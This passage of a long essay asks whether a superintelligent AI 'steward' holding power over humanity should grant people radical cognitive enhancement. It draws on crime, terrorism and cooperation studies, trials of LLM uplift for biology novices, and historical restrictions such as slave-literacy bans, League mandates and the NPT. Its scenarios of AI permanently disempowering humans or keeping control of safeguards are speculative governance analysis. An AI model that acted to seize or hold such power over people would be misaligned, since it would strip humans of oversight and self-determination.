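In the last row of the table, the steward could give the thousandfold increase to hundreds of millions of people and still do more thinking than all of them combined. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that once AIs have a strong enough advantage over humanity, including over any danger it might later pose, they need few resources to keep people alive and flourishing. The infrastructure to protect people from one another would take only a fraction of the resources set aside for them.

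If people were kept away from the physical world, as Nesov suggests, nobody would have to alter their minds to stop them from considering or planning harm. The act limit would be built into the place where they live, so the woman could become a thousand times more capable without becoming any more able to release a plague.

If even AIs that care only slightly about humanity could keep people safe, an aligned steward with the same power should find it easier, so its security reason for withholding enhancement is much weaker. It could still worry about coordinated groups, because a thousand copies of an enhanced woman would think as one, and a billion would together match the steward. But that worry would justify limiting the number of copies at her level, or the steward could grow along with them.

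A person with no direct access to the physical world might find her living conditions hard to accept, because she would depend completely on whoever runs the place she lives in. That dependence is domination even if the host never interferes. She might prefer to give up part of the enhancement and stay in the physical world, and the steward could let her choose.

In Nesov's account, the remaining limit is resources. A given amount of matter can do only so much computation, and a mind spread over several stars would be slow because signals take years to travel between them. The strongest single minds might therefore each need a star. Our galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, or more than 12 for each of the eight billion people alive. At one star each, fewer than four doublings of the population would use them up, which supports a rule like Yudkowsky's, under which anyone who makes copies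 has to provide for them. Most of these stars are also thousands of light years away, so the woman might have a long wait for hers. An aligned steward could honestly explain these limits to her, but it would be giving her the wrong reason if it called the shortage a security problem.

### Close to parity

A strong steward can be generous because of its lead, which disappears at parity. If the woman kept growing, or enough people grew with her, the steward would eventually face the same danger as one that had started with a small advantage. It could stay ahead forever by growing at the same rate, but then nobody would reach parity, and any promise that people were getting closer would be misleading.

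However, people could have much of what parity involves without controlling any weapons or safeguards. Enhancement could enable the woman to follow the steward's forecasts, find their errors and explain them to everyone else while the steward still enforced the ban on engineered plagues. Letting her understand more is less of a security risk than letting her switch the ban off. Bargaining is harder to separate from power, because the steward could listen to her and then ignore her. It would have to bind itself, for example by agreeing that a safeguard could change only with its consent and that of a majority of enhanced people.

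The steward could also gradually share control of the safeguards. Shulman's inspection teams, which include copies from each side of a treaty, suggest how this might work. People whose abilities are close to the steward's could join it in watching for dangerous projects, and any member could raise the alarm. TsviBT's able majority would then do part of the steward's job, and a failure of the steward would no longer disable every protection. Mistakes during the handover could still be irreversible, so the steward would have reason to transfer the most dangerous controls last.

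Even among equals, one bad decision by any of millions of powerful people could be catastrophic if attack is much easier than defence at the highest levels of technology, as Yudkowsky feared when he proposed the Sysop. Someone would then have to tightly control a few technologies indefinitely. If defence is stronger, or can be made stronger, the steward could give up that control. Nobody knows which is true, but people with abilities close to the steward's could study the physics and engineering themselves instead of taking its answer on trust.

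## Studies of whether more able people do more harm

Greater ability could make the woman more likely to succeed if she attempted a catastrophe, but less likely to attempt one. The security case for refusing her assumes that greater ability would make her more dangerous. Nobody has measured either likelihood, but researchers have measured how often people of differing ability commit violent crimes, join terrorist groups and betray a partner in a game, and how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work.

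### Ability and violent crime

The largest of these studies uses Swedish public records. Until 2007, Swedish men had to enlist for military service at 18 to 20 and take a test of general cognitive ability. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, matched the scores of 700,514 men born between 1961 and 1975 with their criminal convictions from 1973 to 2009. They counted offences such as homicide, assault, robbery, threats and arson, but not sexual offences.

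The test sorts men into nine bands, and convictions for violence were rarer in each band than in the one below it. Among men with a full brother in the data, the fitted curve puts the share convicted at roughly 20% in the lowest band, 6% in the middle band and 1% in the highest, though it slightly overestimates the lowest and highest bands.

Something other than ability could produce this pattern, such as a childhood that harms both test scores and behaviour. Adjusting for family income, single motherhood and town size made almost no difference. Among full brothers, who share much of their upbringing, the slope relating ability to violence fell from 0.19 to 0.10. Errors in the test would explain a fall only to between 0.14 and 0.17, so things that brothers share probably explain the rest of the fall. Frisell and colleagues concluded that most of the link remains.

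The brothers' slope is the better guide to enhancement, which would raise a man's ability without changing the family he grew up in. Moving an average man up four bands, or about 30 IQ points, would cut his chance of a violent conviction from 6% to 1% on the original slope, but only to between 2% and 3% on the brothers' slope.

Comparing brothers cannot separate ability from traits such as impulsiveness, which brothers share to a similar degree. Researchers who studied over a million Swedish men found that the sons of men with criminal records tend to score lower on ability tests, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Sons' Intelligence Linked to Fathers' Criminal History*. They attributed the link to genes that father and son share. If some genes affect both ability and crime, raising ability by other means might reduce crime less than the Swedish slope suggests.

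Conviction data also cover only people who get caught. Frisell and colleagues think that less able offenders are probably easier to identify and do worse under questioning. If this explained the whole difference, a violent man in the top band would be only about a sixth as likely to be convicted as one in the middle band. It probably explains some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

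The top band in the Swedish data starts at an IQ of about 126, so it cannot show whether the trend continues among the most able people. *Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz, Savolainen and colleagues, 2015) examined the shape of the relationship between IQ and crime in Finland. It covered more than 20,000 men, nearly all those born there in 1987, according to the psychologist Stewart-Williams in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*. The news site Quartz reports that Schwartz found slightly more crime in the highest IQ category, though the rate was still "much, much lower" than among men with very low scores.

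### People with very high IQs

For *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 about 72 offences, ranging from abusing privileges at work to homicide. Most belonged to a society for people with IQs in the top 0.1%. Others came from elite universities, and a few were in prison in Britain or the United States. He compared them with 756 people with an average IQ of 115.4.

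The high-IQ group admitted to higher rates of 50 of the 72 offences. Oleson and Chappell (2012), in *Self-Reported Violent Offending Among Subjects with Genius-Level IQ Scores*, looked separately at eight offences they classed as violent. The high-IQ group reported more offending and more arrests than the comparison group, but fewer convictions. Among the offenders, a higher IQ went with more robberies, homicides and kidnappings, and fewer suicide attempts.

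Oleson's result and the Swedish one could both be right despite seeming to conflict, because the studies compare different people. Oleson's comparison group was one standard deviation above average, so he compared very able people with fairly able ones. Violence could fall steeply between an IQ of 70 and 120 and then level off or rise.

The evidence for a rise is weak, however. Oleson included prisoners in the high-IQ group but no matching prisoners in the other. He surveyed the high-IQ group in 1997 and the other in 2004. He had to estimate some IQ scores from education or occupation, and people who join high-IQ societies may not resemble other very able people. Self-reports can also mislead in either direction. One subject claimed to have committed more than a dozen unsolved murders. In a sample of 465, one such claim, true or false, could produce most of a correlation between IQ and homicide.

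His finding about convictions is more useful, because it fits what Frisell and colleagues suspected about who gets caught. It is also relevant to the worry that enhanced people could escape accountability. Some of the people he interviewed said ordinary rules mattered for the general public, but their own judgement of right and wrong was a legitimate alternative. The criminologist Travis Hirschi, in a comment on Oleson's book, blamed the group's "perhaps inevitable distance from ordinary mortals" more than its intelligence. The psychologist Stuart Ritchie told Quartz that a fair amount of research finds nothing unusual about the social skills of very able people. If distance from other people does matter, the woman would be much further from her neighbours after a thousandfold increase than any of Oleson's subjects were from theirs.

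### Education and terrorism

Most violent crime takes little planning, so terrorism is probably closer to what a steward would fear. In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), the economist Alan Krueger and the Middle East scholar Jitka Malečková analysed opinion polls from the West Bank and Gaza Strip. They found that support for attacks on Israeli targets was no lower among better-educated or better-off people. They were testing the claim, made by many politicians after the attacks of September 2001, that poverty and lack of schooling caused terrorism.

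An earlier version of the work, *Education, Poverty, Political Violence and Terrorism* (2002), also covers people who took part in violence. Among fighters of Hezbollah's armed wing killed during the 1980s and early 1990s, people from advantaged backgrounds were no rarer than poor and uneducated ones. Israeli settlers who attacked Palestinians in the West Bank in the early 1980s mostly had high-paying occupations. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Roots of Terrorism* says that, in general, better-off and better-educated people are more likely to support and join militant acts.

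Krueger and Malečková called any connection between poverty, education and terrorism "indirect, complicated, and probably quite weak", according to NBER's *Poverty and Low Education Don't Cause Terrorism*. They did not conclude that education causes terrorism. Education is also only a rough guide to ability. And a militant group with more volunteers than it needs may pick the educated ones, so its membership would reflect the group's preferences as well as who wants to join.

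For their article *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?* (2009), which grew into the book *Engineers of jihad* (2016), the social scientists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog compiled a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They could determine the education of 284, of whom 69% had been to university, compared with about 12% of young people in the Arab world at the time. Among the 178 whose subject they could identify, 44% had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the same countries.

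The evidence doesn't support the explanation that terrorists recruit engineers to build bombs. Gambetta and Hertog told Good Authority that only 15% of the engineers whose roles they could identify made bombs, and that engineers were no more likely than other graduates to do technical work. They also doubt that groups with more engineers did more damage. The IRA in Northern Ireland and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka were highly destructive, and their members were largely working class and had little education.

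Gambetta and Hertog propose two other causes. The first is that, from the 1970s on, many Muslim countries trained ambitious students for careers that their economies then failed to provide. In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs, only 2 of the 20 militants whose field of study is known were engineers. But engineers were also prominent among militants in Western countries, where graduates faced no such crisis, so Gambetta and Hertog add a second cause, a mindset that favors order and clear answers. This would explain why they found almost no engineers in violent left-wing groups outside the Muslim world. Cherif (2016) notes in a review of the book that engineers made up 38% of Palestinian fighters in the Islamist group Hamas but 11.7% of those in its secular rival Fatah.

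These results lend some support to Persson and Savulescu's fear that ability does not protect people from murderous ideas. They also suggest a risk in the steward's own policy, because people who have worked hard and see their ambitions blocked seem more prone to violence than people who never had the chance. A steward that led millions of people to expect enhancement and then kept delaying it might create the same resentment. So might one that enhanced them and then blocked most of what they wanted to do. But Gambetta and Hertog call the share of engineers who become militants "miniscule", so the fact that somebody is an engineer is almost no evidence of whether she is dangerous.

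### Cooperation between able people

All of these studies compare people whose abilities differ for reasons that nobody controlled. In the laboratory, researchers can at least control who interacts with whom. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested students at a British university for intelligence and sorted them into higher- and lower-scoring groups, without telling them the basis for the sorting. The experiments involved 792 students, some of them in groups sorted by personality or in unsorted groups.

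The main game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 48 points. If both defect, each earns 25. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player earns 12. After each round, there is a 75% chance that the same pair plays another.

Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but by the end the high-scoring group cooperated 80% to 90% of the time and the low-scoring group about 40%. Proto and colleagues trace much of the gap to the low-scoring players' habit of defecting after a round in which both had cooperated, which gained them two points but lost their partner's trust.

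The more able players were not simply kinder. In the questionnaires, the two groups gave similar answers about whether they cooperated because it was right or felt nice. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. Cooperating is less worthwhile when another round is less likely. Suppose a player expects her partner either to cooperate until betrayed or always to defect. With a 75% chance of another round, she does better by cooperating if she thinks there is at least a 16% chance that her partner is the first kind. With a 50% chance of another round, that threshold rises to 38%.

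The more able players therefore seem to have been better at seeing and acting on their long-term interests. This is reassuring where people will go on needing each other, but less so for someone who could win everything in one move. She would face no next round, and defecting always earns more in the last round. The steward can influence whether an enhanced person is in that position. As long as she expects others to notice a betrayal and be able to respond, greater ability should make her more cooperative.

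The researchers also ran sessions that mixed students of all scores. The higher-scoring half cooperated more and seemed to teach the others to do the same, and the two halves' earnings converged. That seems to rule out the more able exploiting the less able. But these players did not know their partners' scores. When Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues revealed the scores in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2024), cooperation fell because more able players trusted less able partners less. In a second game, players had to agree on whose preferred outcome to choose. The more able players tried to force their own, but gave way when the stakes were very unequal.

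Everyone would know that the woman was enhanced, so the second experiment fits her case better. In that experiment, the more able people mistrusted the less able, and not in response to any bad behaviour. If enhanced people expected ordinary people to be unreliable partners, they might deal only with each other, which is roughly the close-knit elite that TsviBT feared.

### Whether AI help makes beginners more dangerous

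The danger also depends on how likely an attempt is to succeed. Nobody can enhance people and then measure how much more dangerous they have become, but researchers have tested how much uplift an AI tool gives unenhanced people without relevant training.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, each worked alone on five tasks that used safe materials to model laboratory work that could be misused. A random half could use the internet and the best AI models then on sale, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the study's main measure.

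The trial was too small to show that AI didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, even when they did not finish.

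Small gains can compound when a project has many steps. If AI made each of three successive tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, and the gains multiplied, the whole sequence would be about 2.9 times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues estimated only a 1.32-fold gain for the three central tasks, with a similarly wide range, so there is no sign of such compounding in the trial.

The trial also measured participants' own ability with a test of nonverbal reasoning. Among people without AI, those who scored higher were more likely to succeed at keeping cells alive (odds ratio 1.95). The estimate was almost the same among people with AI (1.84), although that result could have been due to chance. So natural ability helped with practical work, and the AI did not clearly replace it. This is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring how much ability raises the chance of success, and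 it concerns an ordinary laboratory skill.

A second study found a much larger effect on tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a beginner using them.

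The two trials probably differ because AI can answer a question for someone more easily than it can do laboratory work for them. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave them wrong materials, and beginners had trouble spotting the mistakes. Both problems could shrink. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025 and warn against using their result to estimate the worst that newer systems could do. A thousandfold enhancement would remove the second problem, since the woman would be expert enough to spot the mistakes herself.

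### Fewer attackers, more dangerous ones

The studies of crime and cooperation mostly suggest that more able people are less likely to try to harm others. The trials suggest that help, and perhaps ability, makes people better at whatever they try. The overall danger depends on which effect is larger.

If 60 of a thousand ordinary people each injured one person, and 10 of a thousand enhanced people each injured ten, the enhanced group would have a sixth as many violent people but 100 victims instead of 60. Judged only by convictions, it would look much safer. Frisell and colleagues recorded whether a man had ever committed a violent crime, not how much harm he did. They also looked at the most serious offences and found that men convicted of robbery or homicide scored slightly lower than violent offenders in general. But ordinary murder requires little skill, so those scores are not evidence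 about crimes that only very able people could commit.

The Swedish slopes imply that 30 extra IQ points cut the chance of a violent conviction by a factor of between about two and a half and six. If attempts to cause a catastrophe fell by the same factor, a generous assumption, the danger would still rise if those 30 points made an attempt more than six times as likely to succeed. For the thousandfold increase, suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds now and nearly every attempt would succeed afterwards. The woman's chance of trying would then have to fall a hundredfold to keep the risk the same.

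| Study | Quantity it bears on | What it suggests | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisell and colleagues | Chance of trying | Falls as ability rises, though perhaps less than it appears | Swedish men, with no distinctions above an IQ of about 126 |
| Oleson | Chance of trying, and of avoiding punishment | May level off or rise at the top; able offenders avoid conviction more often | Volunteers and prisoners with an average IQ near 149 |
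| Krueger and Malečková | Chance of trying | Education gives no clear protection against political violence | Palestinians, Hezbollah fighters, Israeli settlers |
| Gambetta and Hertog | Chance of trying, and indirectly of succeeding | Depends on ambitions and outlook; more engineers did not clearly mean more damage | Mostly Islamist militants |
| Proto and colleagues | Chance of trying | Falls if people expect to meet again | University students |
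| Hong and colleagues | Chance of succeeding, and number of capable people | A modest gain per task, very uncertain | Beginners using 2025 models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chance of succeeding, and number of capable people | A large gain on computer tasks | Beginners |

The two trials are also relevant to how many capable people there are, because a tool that turns beginners into competent technicians would let more people attempt something dangerous. A steward worried about this would have reason to limit what its tools did for everyone, whatever it decided about the woman.

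Most people never attempt serious violence, so an average can obscure who poses the danger. *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions* bases its title figure on 32 years of Swedish national records. Per person, that 1% was convicted of violent crimes at about 170 times the rate of everyone else, a far larger difference than any between IQ bands. If catastrophic violence were even roughly as concentrated, a steward would reduce the danger far more by choosing carefully whom to enhance than by limiting how much to enhance them.

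A test for ordinary violence might miss potential militants. The typical violent offender in Sweden has below-average ability, while the militants Gambetta and Hertog traced were mostly university students or graduates. A steward that screened applicants only for a history of fights and threats could let through someone who had planned an attack for years without ever hitting anyone, so it would also need to ask about grievances and beliefs.

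### Why IQ may not predict radical enhancement

Even the most favourable of these results may be weak evidence about a thousandfold increase, which would take the woman far outside the human range. The people in Oleson's study were perhaps three standard deviations above average. They thought at roughly the same speed as everyone else, needed jobs and friends, and could go to prison. A thousand fast copies of one person would share few of these constraints. Some of the peacefulness of able people may come from the constraints rather than from ability, since someone with a good career has more to lose by punching someone.

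The Swedish scores are also relative. The army reset the scale each year to keep the average the same, so the study shows that men who ranked higher in their year were less violent. It can't show whether the benefit comes from rank or from ability itself. If it comes from rank, because the highest scorers do better at school and get better jobs, enhancing one man would make him less violent, but enhancing everybody by 30 points would leave the ranks unchanged and might not reduce violence. If it comes from ability itself, for instance from foreseeing consequences, enhancing everybody would help.

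Enhancement would also be sudden, whereas able people have had their abilities since childhood and have learned alongside others how to live with them. TsviBT's worry that people might become more capable but not wiser concerns this difference, and none of these studies follows anyone whose ability jumped in adulthood. The studies also don't cover accidents or well-meant mistakes, which account for part of the catastrophic risk. The violent-crime studies count only people who meant to cause harm or knowingly risked it.

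A steward could fill some of these gaps by pacing enhancement. Suppose 20,000 similar people wanted a gain of 30 IQ points, and a lottery gave it to half of them now and the rest ten years later. If 2% of the people who waited and 1% of those enhanced committed a violent crime during those ten years, that would be about 200 people compared with 100. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the steward would have good evidence that the enhancement itself reduced violence. People below parity could check the count themselves.

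The lottery would provide much less evidence about the rarest and worst acts, and no direct evidence about larger gains. The steward would have to run it again at 60 points and at every step after that, each time relying on the last group's behaviour to predict the behaviour of people already beginning to differ from them.

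## Restrictions on other people's powers in the historical record

Even if a steward paced enhancement through careful trials, people would have to trust it to take the next step when the results came in. Governments have often put weaker people in that position by denying them a capability that was supposedly dangerous or that they supposedly weren't ready for. Legislators in the American South banned teaching enslaved people to read. The League of Nations placed former colonies under foreign rule until they could govern themselves. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries forgo nuclear weapons while a few keep them.

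### Reading and rebellion

In 1830 the North Carolina legislature strengthened an 1818 ban on teaching enslaved people to read or write. NC Anchor, an online history of the state, reprints the act, which begins with the legislators' claim that literacy among enslaved people tended "to excite dissatisfaction in their minds and to produce insurrection and rebellion". The legislators were concerned about injury to "the citizens of this state", who did not include enslaved people.

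The penalties varied by race. A white teacher faced a fine of $100 to $200 or prison, a free person of colour 20 to 39 lashes, and an enslaved person 39 lashes. Teaching arithmetic was exempt. The legislators didn't explain the exemption, but arithmetic made workers more useful to their owners without enabling them to read pamphlets, which might have made them a threat.

Southern officials did fear rebellion. In 1829 David Walker, a free Black man in Boston, published a pamphlet urging enslaved people to resist, and copies reached the South. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal charity, officials there destroyed the copies they found, and Georgia offered a bounty for Walker's capture. North Carolina also banned bringing in any publication that might inspire resistance, with death as the penalty for a second offence. In 1831 Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher in Virginia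 who could read, led a rebellion that killed more than 50 white people. North Carolina then banned enslaved and free people of colour from preaching at meetings where enslaved people from different families gathered.

The North Carolina General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Slaves and Free Persons of Color* also barred enslaved people from carrying or keeping a gun, sword or club, and allowed anyone to seize such a weapon. Unlike this direct limit on weapons, the reading ban limited people's abilities, and it applied even to someone who only wanted to read the Bible.

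The legislators probably did fear rebellion, but that reason was still a pretext, since it would not by itself support the ban. People rebelled because they were enslaved, and slaveholders could have removed the danger by freeing them. Instead, they cited the danger as grounds for keeping people ignorant.

A steward could reason in the same way without lying. It might correctly forecast that enhanced people would be more likely to resist its rule. Anyone judging that forecast would also have to ask what those people would be resisting, and whether the steward could remove the grievance instead of restricting enhancement. The earlier calculations treated the risk that each enhanced person poses as a fixed number, but it depends partly on how the steward treats people.

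The 1830 act had no end date and set no condition for repeal. Neighbouring South Carolina passed its own ban in 1834. In *The Negro Law of South Carolina* (1848), John Belton O'Neall, a respected judge in the state, wrote that this ban "grew out of a feverish state of excitement", which outsiders had provoked by meddling with slavery. O'Neall was no abolitionist, and he addressed his readers as fellow masters, but he wrote that the excitement had since subsided and hoped that the state would repeal the law. The people harmed by the ban could not vote, and South Carolina still had it when the Civil War began in 1861.

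### Peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves"

After the First World War, the victors set out how Germany's colonies and the Ottoman Empire's Arab lands would be governed in Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations. The article, reproduced in the United Nations' *Question of Palestine*, describes the inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" in the strenuous conditions of the modern world, and their well-being and development as "a sacred trust of civilization". "Advanced nations" whose resources, experience or geographical position suited them to the role would act as tutors.

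The inhabitants were denied self-government more because they were considered unready than because they were considered dangerous, much as Mill had excluded supposedly immature societies from his principle of liberty. They had no say in the decision. But the tutors, known as mandatories, had to report to the League every year, and a commission of experts examined the reports.

Article 22 treated the territories differently. It provisionally recognised former Ottoman lands such as Iraq as independent nations, which would receive advice and assistance until they could stand alone. South West Africa, the former German colony that is now Namibia, received no such promise, and South Africa could govern it under South African law as an integral part of its own territory.

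Britain held the League of Nations mandate for Iraq, where a large revolt broke out in 1920. In 1931 the League's commission published general tests of readiness for independence. A territory needed a working administration, enough revenue, the ability to defend itself and keep the peace, and courts that treated everyone equally. Iraq joined the League as an independent state in October 1932. The League's *Resolution on Mandates* (1946), passed as the League was closing down, credited it with helping Iraq reach "complete independence". That overstated Iraq's independence, since Britain had secured the right to keep air bases there and reoccupied the country in 1941.

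Iraq's release also shows how hard it is to judge readiness. In August 1933, less than a year after independence, Iraqi soldiers killed at least several hundred Assyrians, members of a Christian minority. The commission had worried about minorities and obtained guarantees for them. A steward might cite the massacre as a reason to keep a restriction longer, because the people who die when a restriction ends too early are often not the ones who asked for it to end. But it is far from clear whether more years of British rule would have made Iraq's minorities safer, and Britain had itself bombed Iraqi villages to keep order.

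South Africa kept control of South West Africa (now Namibia), which it had governed under a League of Nations mandate. The League, which had supervised the mandates, dissolved in 1946, and South Africa rejected a United Nations proposal for supervision no stricter than the League's. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate terminated in 1966, and in 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal. The Council then asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's highest court, what legal consequences that presence had for other countries.

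In *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971), the ICJ found by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw immediately from South West Africa. By 11 votes to 4, it found that UN members had to treat South Africa's presence as illegal and avoid any dealings that implied otherwise. The judges reasoned that a mandatory's rights rested entirely on its obligations, so a government that disowned the obligations couldn't keep the rights, and the mandate could be ended without its consent. They also held that, after half a century of change, there could be little doubt that the ultimate aim of the sacred trust was self-determination and independence. The ruling in effect gave South West Africa a way out of the mandate, which Article 22 had not provided.

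South Africa had offered to prove that apartheid promoted the inhabitants' well-being. The judges did not need the evidence, because South Africa openly aimed at complete physical separation of the races, which they regarded as a denial of fundamental human rights whatever its purpose. They also declined South Africa's proposal for a plebiscite in the territory, because its presence there was already illegal. The refusal was awkward in a case about self-determination, though South Africa would have helped to supervise the vote. Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice dissented because he thought that nobody had validly revoked the mandate and that South Africa was still bound by its duties under it.

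South Africa stayed anyway, and Namibia became independent only in 1990, after a long war. Iraq waited about 12 years for independence and Namibia about 70, although the same treaty article governed both. The difference in wording mattered, and so did the governing powers' interests. Britain could give up direct rule and keep its bases, while South Africa wanted to absorb its neighbour.

The League's collapse may be the most instructive part for a steward. A steward might promise to report to a human council and then find, decades later, that the council no longer exists. Unless the original arrangement named a successor, the steward would have to decide for itself whether anyone could still supervise it.

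### The bargain over nuclear weapons

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. In the preamble, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, the parties cite the devastation that a nuclear war would bring to all mankind and their belief that more nuclear-armed states would make one more likely. This reason applies to everyone, including the countries that forgo nuclear weapons.

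The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as a country that exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967. The five are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They must not pass such weapons to anyone. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. Under Article VI, all members must negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and achieving nuclear disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

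According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, many of the countries without nuclear weapons called the bargain unfair from the start, and Argentina described it as "the disarmament of the disarmed". But they gave up less than that phrase suggests. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that dozens of countries have the money, scientists and engineers to build a bomb. The treaty leaves that ability alone, and Article IV even supports some of it. Countries without nuclear weapons are forbidden to use the ability to build them, and inspectors check that they comply, so the treaty works much more like an act limit than the literacy laws did.

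The restriction on nuclear weapons seems to have worked fairly well. In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. According to the same analysis, no country has produced a nuclear weapon while under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections. North Korea left the treaty three years before its first test in 2006. Knox and Squassoni (2021) add that South Africa dismantled the half-dozen bombs it had built.

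None of this proves that the treaty was the cause. A country that never wanted a bomb loses nothing by signing, so members would have fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty did nothing. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a companion piece, reports that 6 of 13 statistical studies found less proliferation among members, while the other 7 found mixed results or no significant link. The study it rates best, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. It estimated that a member had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, about a sixth of the 6.65% chance for a non-member. However, governments have good reason to hide the ambitions that such a comparison has to measure.

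A steward would face the same difficulty if it offered enhancement to people who accepted limits on what they could do. If they behaved better than everyone else, the limits might have restrained them, or harmless people might have been the most willing to accept limits. A lottery like the one described for enhancement would distinguish between these explanations, though no one could run one for treaty membership.

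The inspectors' record is mixed too. In 1991, after the Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq, an NPT member, had a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. The inspectors had missed the programme, and the IAEA then gave them stronger powers. In the early 2000s the American government claimed that Iraq again had active programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. UN inspectors under Hans Blix found no evidence of any, and they were right, but the United States was powerful enough to ignore their findings and invaded in 2003.

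### The charge of nuclear apartheid

India never joined the NPT, and in May 1998 it tested five nuclear devices. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the decision in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He borrowed the name of the South African policy to describe a world divided by treaty into nuclear haves and have-nots. He asked why nuclear weapons would make India dangerous if they made the five recognized nuclear powers safer. China had attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and he accused it of helping Pakistan to build one. India's repeated proposals for universal disarmament had failed.

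Singh was particularly angry that the treaty's members extended it indefinitely and without conditions in 1995, when its original 25-year term ended. He thought this made the nuclear states' position permanent and removed any pressure on them to disarm. He also cited the ICJ's unanimous 1996 finding that states are obliged to pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament. He wrote that all five nuclear states had decried the finding.

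His critics included other South Asians. A writer in Himal, a magazine about the region, argued that India had been more secure in 1998 than ten years earlier and that the tests betrayed its own doctrine that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent". The writer also argued that the talk of fighting nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the real reason for the tests. If that is right, a complaint about an unfair restriction can be a pretext. Pakistan carried out its own tests about two weeks after India's.

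A reasonable answer to Singh's question is that the risk of nuclear war probably grows with the number of countries able to start one, so a world with 30 nuclear states could be more dangerous than a world with nine, even if each of the 30 were as careful as France. This justifies having few nuclear states, but not these five in particular, whose special status rests on having tested before 1967. Similarly, a steward might be right that one superintelligence is safer than a million, and the woman could accept its forecast and still ask why the steward should be the one. Being first is a poor reason, though handing the position to someone else might be dangerous too.

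Disarmament under Article VI was supposed to make the inequality temporary. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from a peak of around 70,000 in the 1980s to 12,241 in January 2025 (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). The United States and Russia hold 90% of these warheads. Some of the nine nuclear-armed countries are now adding to their stocks, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

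In May 2026, the NPT's members failed to agree on a final document at their third review conference in a row. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), an early draft affirmed that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, but the last version left this out. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, told the nuclear states it was wrong to assume that other countries would keep their side of the bargain if the nuclear states neglected theirs.

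The conference broke down over Iran. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that the United States and Israel had begun a war against Iran on 28 February, which President Trump said was meant to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon. Iran has enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade, insists that its nuclear programme is civilian, and has not let inspectors into the sites the United States bombed in June 2025. Israel has nuclear weapons and has never joined the treaty. Each side accuses the other of breaking the law, and nobody else can fully check either side's claims about the programme while inspectors are shut out.

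### What separated the cases

| Restriction | Who bore the cost | Had they agreed? | What bound the restrictor | Who else could judge | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy bans | Enslaved people | No | Nothing, though white teachers faced fines | Nobody the enslaved could appeal to | None; ended with slavery |
| Mandate for Iraq | Iraqis | No, and many revolted | Annual reports and a promise to leave | The League | Independence in 1932, with British bases |
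| Mandate for South West Africa | Its inhabitants | No | Annual reports, until the League dissolved | The UN and the ICJ | South Africa refused until 1990 |
| NPT | Countries without nuclear weapons | Yes, some under pressure | A duty to negotiate disarmament | Inspectors, for countries without the weapons | Members may leave; the nuclear states have not disarmed |

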